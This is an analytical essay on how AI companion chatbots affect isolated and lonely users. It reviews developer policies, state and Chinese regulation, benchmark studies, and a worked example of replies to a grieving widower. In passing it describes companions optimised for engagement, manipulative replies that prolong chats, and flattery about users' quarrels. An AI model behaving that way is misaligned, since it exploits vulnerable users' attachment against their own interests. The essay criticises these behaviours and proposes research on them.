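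OpenAI's measure of "emotional reliance" comes close to measuring displacement. Search Engine Journal summarises the term as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from people or interfere with daily life. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that OpenAI would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%.

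That range covers conversations about distress generally, not just reliance. OpenAI also measured the replies against its own standard, and a reply can meet that standard without leading the user to see anyone. The definition of reliance also fits isolated people poorly. Search Engine Journal writes that the model should notice when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support, and then encourage contact with people and professional help. Anyone who has nobody else will meet that description from the start, even if they use the chatbot sensibly.

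Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgment. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company wants Claude to support users who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard fits isolated people better than one based on how much they use the model, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

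Character.AI's main measures address time spent and users' age, and neither helps isolated adults meet other people. The company notifies users after an hour on the platform, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

Commercial incentives can undo any of these rules. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese AI companion with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. If developers reward a model for long conversations, it may learn not to suggest that a user go out.

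### What the law requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Their other requirements mainly concern disclosure. China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in December 2025.

| | Reminder that it is not a person | Prompt to take a break | Replacement of human contact |
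|---|---|---|---|
| California | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | Not addressed |
| New York | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | None | Not addressed |
| China, 2025 draft | When a user seems over-dependent | After two hours of continuous use | Providers may not make it a design goal |

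These intervals suit very long sessions. A man who talks to his companion for 40 minutes every evening spends almost five hours a week with it but never reaches the two-hour or three-hour mark in one session. He would see one notice each evening in New York, but in California he would see none if the app is obviously a chatbot.

The Chinese draft is the only one of the three that mentions replacing human contact, but it prohibits only aiming to do so. Few companies set out to replace their users' friends, but a companion could still replace them because its developers wanted people to enjoy it.

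The draft would also require providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It would bar providers from offering older users a simulation of a relative. A ban like this might affect dolls such as Hyodol, which acts as a grandchild, if regulators count an invented grandchild as a relative.

### How models respond to attachment

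Researchers can test a model by sending it the sort of message that attached users write. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published such a test, INTIMA, in 2025. They wrote 368 prompts covering 31 kinds of companionship behaviour, and classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither. All four models they tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

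Tests like this also credit a reply with maintaining a boundary if it sends the user to other people, even when it is so abrupt that the user closes the app and talks to nobody. Testers can't tell from a single message whether a companion remembers that the user turned down a suggestion yesterday, or drops the subject once the conversation becomes pleasant. A better test would simulate several weeks with one isolated user, whose sister is dead and whose bus no longer runs, and check whether the companion's suggestions fit those circumstances.

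Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's 2026 revision adds a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. When a model steers users toward other people, using what it remembers about them matters more than eloquence, because advising someone to call a sister who has died would be worse than giving no advice.

### Reminders and time limits

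Reminders that a companion is a machine are easy to write into law and to check. They protect people who might otherwise be deceived, such as children or people with dementia. But most adults who use companions seem to know this already, as Sahandi and Banks's survey suggested, so a reminder gives those users no new reason to contact other people.

Reminding users that a companion is an AI may also make it less comforting. In experiments published in 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned that AI was the source. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, have argued that compulsory reminders could hurt isolated users in particular. Someone who feels alone might feel more so when told that the one thing that makes them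 feel supported isn't a person.

This argument concerns a risk, and the experiments on labels measured how people felt about a message, not what happened to isolated users over months. Timing probably matters. A notice when the app opens is unlikely to upset anyone who chose to download it, but the same notice could seem cruel while a woman is describing the night her husband died. A law that schedules notices by the hour can't take into account what the user is talking about.

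Time limits are based on the idea that users will spend the time taken from the companion with people. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is the best evidence for this, since two weeks without AI slightly increased contact and reduced loneliness. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned improvement, 8.8% mentioned worse or mixed experiences, and 18.8% mentioned seeking out more interaction, for instance by staying longer in conversations.

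In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much changes after one week contributed to the later fall in loneliness. Greater satisfaction with social life accounted for about 0.05 standard deviations of the fall, and more time socialising for about 0.03. The estimates are uncertain and come from separate models, but they suggest that a time limit does little good if people spend the freed time in company they don't enjoy.

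Isolated people spend nearly all their free hours alone, so if a companion limited their use, they would spend most of the freed time alone too. The people in the experiment mostly used ChatGPT for work and had colleagues and relatives to ask instead. They had also agreed to stop using it in return for money, whereas a man whose companion cuts him off at nine o'clock hasn't agreed to stop.

Users can set their own limits, but those who use a companion most seem least likely to. *Living with AI Companions* found that 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who returned to the study after a year had stopped using it. It also found that the odds of still using a chatbot nearly doubled with each standard deviation of heavier use at the start. If an average user had a 75% chance of continuing, someone whose use was one standard deviation heavier would have had about an 85% chance. People who mainly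 wanted company were no more or less likely to stop than other users.

The most defensible limit is one the user has already expressed. When a user says goodbye, the companion should say goodbye too. Developers can remove teasing and needy replies to a goodbye without taking away anything users enjoyed.

### Advice, one step or an introduction

Cautious models tend to give general advice to see friends, which is easy for developers to provide. Most lonely people have already thought of this, but fear of a cold reception, a bad hip, the price of a taxi or the lack of anyone to call stops them. Even the American students who used Nod completed few of its social challenges, though they were young, mobile and surrounded by people their own age.

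Help with one specific step has better evidence behind it. Such help is the core of behavioural activation, the planning technique. In Hong Kong, this technique seemed to do slightly more lasting good than friendly calls, and in another trial it increased social connection among housebound older adults. Human volunteers and coaches gave that help. A companion can ask the same questions, but users may find a chatbot easier to ignore than a volunteer who will call again.

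A step can also fail after the user takes it. Suppose a woman who expects people to dislike her finally texts an old colleague and gets no reply. Her belief now seems confirmed. A good companion would tell her beforehand that this might happen, ask what else could explain a silence, and help her choose a first step that doesn't depend on one person's answer. Going to a coffee morning at the library, for example, is safer in this respect than texting someone who may have changed their number.

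Connecting a user directly to a person or group removes the hardest part of making contact, which is finding someone willing. The evidence for human contact is also stronger than the evidence for anything a chatbot says. For example, texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting the chatbot Sam did not. Some devices already connect users to family, such as BOCCO emo, which reads relatives' messages aloud.

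The obstacle is finding enough people. In the Texan telephone programme, 16 callers served 120 participants. A companion company offering the same service to 10,000 isolated users would need more than 1,300 callers, plus staff to train them and handle reports of trouble. Introducing users to each other would cost less and let each of them be useful to somebody. But lonely older people are attractive targets for fraud, and a company that makes introductions becomes responsible for checking who it introduces. It also shouldn't pass on anything a user has confided. For example, a man who is glad to meet another pigeon keeper may be horrified if that person knows about his drinking.

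General assistants could take a smaller step and suggest a person who might enjoy answering a practical question. If a user has said she would like to know her neighbours better and then asks how to prune a pear tree, the assistant could answer and add that the man next door, whose tree she has mentioned, might enjoy being asked. The same remark would irritate a user who has expressed no such wish. Withholding the answer to force a conversation would be worse, since the user would ask another assistant.

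### A widower of 78

Suppose a 78-year-old man has been talking to a companion model most evenings since his wife died in the spring. One night he writes, without asking for anything, that it is the only one he talks to.

The companion could only comfort him: "I'm glad you told me. The evenings sound very quiet now. I'm here whenever you want to talk. What was she like?" He would probably feel better for an hour or so, as people did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. The reply asks a good question about his wife, and it doesn't sound jealous or discourage him from seeing anyone. But if the companion answers this way every night for a year, he may still have no contact with other people, and the trials give little reason to expect lasting relief from conversation alone.

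A blunt referral would avoid that problem but create another. The model might say, "I'm only an AI and can't replace human connection. I'd encourage you to reach out to friends or family, or to join a local bereavement group." All of this is true, but he has just explained that there is nobody he talks to, so the advice tells him to do something he has already failed to do. It also responds to something he confided by sending him elsewhere. OpenAI's guidance on suicidal users rejects something similar. One of the replies it forbids begins by saying the model isn't a therapist and encourages the user to find one. The same guidance tells models to help people feel heard, and never to change the subject or quit the conversation.

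Or the companion could comfort him and invite him to choose one small step: "That's a lot of quiet, and I'm happy to keep talking tonight. Is there anyone you sometimes think about getting back in touch with, or somewhere you used to like going? If so, we could work out a first step. If not, I'd like to hear about your day."

Perhaps he mentions Ken from the bowls club, whom he hasn't seen since the funeral. The companion asks whether he would rather ring, write or turn up on Saturday. He picks a text, because Ken is deaf. They write two lines together, and the companion asks what he'll do if Ken doesn't answer. He says he'll go on Saturday anyway, since the others will be there. A few days later, the companion asks how it went. If he hasn't sent the text, it asks what got in the way, without telling him off.

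This reply keeps whatever relief the first one gives, because it starts with what he said and doesn't end the conversation. It also adds the part of behavioural activation that seems to make the benefit last. The chatbot trials above don't show that he would send the text, so its advantage over comfort alone is plausible but unproven. Its advantage over the referral is more certain, because he has still had a conversation even if the suggestion fails.

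"I'm happy to keep talking" is close to a claim of feeling, so a developer worried about relationship-seeking might prefer "we can keep talking". The companion also shouldn't tell him that it would miss him, or that it understands exactly what he is going through. His remark could be an early sign of something worse. If he added that he couldn't see the point of going on, the companion should ask directly about suicide and help him reach a crisis line before bringing up the bowls club.

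### Paternalism and rejection

Users steered toward other people might reasonably object that they asked for company, not help with their social lives. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from OpenAI's 2026 Spec warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may mention consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, as it would with someone about to send an angry email. It should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

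On this view, the companion may remind the widower that he said he missed the bowls club, but it must not decide for him that he needs the club and make its conversation duller after nine o'clock to get him to go.

Knox and colleagues make the opposing case with the example of a smoker who is trying to quit but still wants a cigarette now. Whoever gives them one serves that wish at the expense of the deeper one. They list designing only for immediate wishes among the possible causes of harmful companions. A lonely user may similarly want another hour of easy chat tonight and friends by Christmas. A companion that never mentions the wish for friends is also favoring one wish over the other.

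The two views are compatible if the companion asks users in the first week or two whether they would like to see more of other people and whether they want help with it. Some will sincerely say no, like the retired surveyor who likes living alone and has nothing to gain from being steered. Only about half of the isolated Canadians who were not lonely wanted more social activities, so loneliness together with a stated wish for company is a better trigger for steering than low contact alone. The companion could ask again every few months, because people's answers change after an illness or a death.

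Suggesting that a user confide in someone else can hurt if it comes at the wrong moment, even if the user would otherwise welcome it. People confide in companions partly because they expect no judgment, and "have you thought of telling a friend?" can sound like "please stop telling me". The risk is greatest for people who already expect rejection. It probably helps if the companion responds to what the user said before suggesting anything, and makes clear that the conversation can continue whether or not the user takes the suggestion. If the user declines, the companion should leave the subject alone for a while, because repeating the suggestion every night would be nagging.

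A companion that withdraws to make room for people would risk making the user feel more rejected. Knox and colleagues discuss how relationships with AI have no natural end, and quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the AI if their conversations ever had to stop. They suggest that a happy ending might be easier to bear than a deletion. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home. A similar ending could work for a user who now has a busy week and is ready to stop, but it would be a poor way to treat someone who has nobody else.

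### The wrong person, or nobody

A companion model has only the user's account of their relationships. Suppose an isolated woman mentions a son who lives nearby and whom she hasn't seen since January. She doesn't mention that he used to take her pension, or that she chose to stop seeing him. A model trained to encourage family contact may suggest ringing him, and if she is lonely enough, an enthusiastic suggestion might persuade her to do it.

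The safest approach is to let the user name the person to contact. The companion can ask who they would like to hear from, and not press if they hesitate or change the subject. If the user describes fear, threats or someone controlling their money, the companion should stop suggesting contact with that person and offer to find a specialist service or an adviser. OpenAI's sample reply about unsupportive friends shows how easily a general rule can go wrong. It suggests that the friends may care even though they don't always understand, which is often true but dangerous to suggest if the friends are cruel. The reply also suggests talking to someone else the user trusts.

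Automatic alerts carry a similar risk. The Chinese draft would have companies notify an older person's emergency contact when their life, health or property is in danger. In many families this could save a life. But relatives are often the people who exploit older adults, and the woman's son may be the contact on file. The user should be able to choose a contact outside the family and change that contact privately.

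Some users can't name anyone to contact because they have outlived their friends, moved to a town where they know no one, or been ill for so long that everyone drifted away. Asking them whom they miss may only bring up people who have died. A companion model should instead steer them toward services and groups, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer, a lunch club with transport, or a library session where it is normal to arrive alone.

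The companion has to do more in this case. Before it mentions a club, it should check that the club still meets, what it costs, whether there are steps and how the user would get there. Current models can search for most of this and help make the phone call. A made-up or out-of-date suggestion would do real harm. A man who works up the courage to go and pays for a taxi, only to find that the hall closed two years ago, may not try again.

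Some users will still have no option for human contact, because they live too far away, are too ill or face a six-month waiting list. A companion that goes on suggesting it keeps reminding them of what they can't have. For these users, comfort is a legitimate aim in itself, and the developer should judge the companion by whether it makes their evenings more bearable. The companion should check from time to time whether anything has changed. It should also be honest if asked whether it can replace people, since it can't notice from the next room that the user has fallen or sit with them in hospital.

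For the same reason, limits and reminders should be gentlest for people who have nobody else. A student who loses access to a companion at ten o'clock can talk to a flatmate instead, but a housebound widow has no one to turn to.

### Which recommendations rest on trials

| Recommendation | Support from trials | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Let users leave when they say goodbye | An experiment showed that manipulative replies prolong chats | That the extra minutes have little value |
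| Don't flatter users about their quarrels | Experiments found less willingness to make amends and less satisfaction with other people | That isolated users respond in the same way |
| Connect users to a person or group | Students' phone calls and texts with a peer reduced loneliness | That a companion company can do this safely and at scale |
| Help with one step the user chooses | Some benefit when human volunteers or coaches did it | That users will act on a chatbot's help |
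| Avoid frequent reminders during personal conversations | Labels made people feel less heard | That this harms isolated users over time |
| Don't rely on time limits | Two weeks without AI helped mainstream users a little | That people with nobody would gain less, or lose |
| Comfort first, and keep talking | Short-term relief from chatbots that make people feel heard | That comfort makes a suggestion easier to accept |
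| Ask before steering, and let the user name the person | None | All of it |

Researchers could test several of these judgments fairly cheaply. They could recruit 150 isolated people who say they want more company and give them all the same companion for 60 evenings. Each evening, the companion would be randomly assigned either to offer help with one step or only to talk, and the next day the user would report how many people they had spoken to. That would give 9,000 evenings of data, and researchers could compare each person's reports after the two kinds of evening.

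One evening's suggestion might affect the whole week and make the comparison less reliable, so the researchers would also need a group whose companion never made suggestions and a group with no companion. They should ask about bad outcomes as carefully as good ones, including unanswered messages, visits that went badly and contact with someone the user had been right to avoid, such as a son who took their pension. A companion that doubled the number of phone calls would still be a failure if many of them were to people like that.
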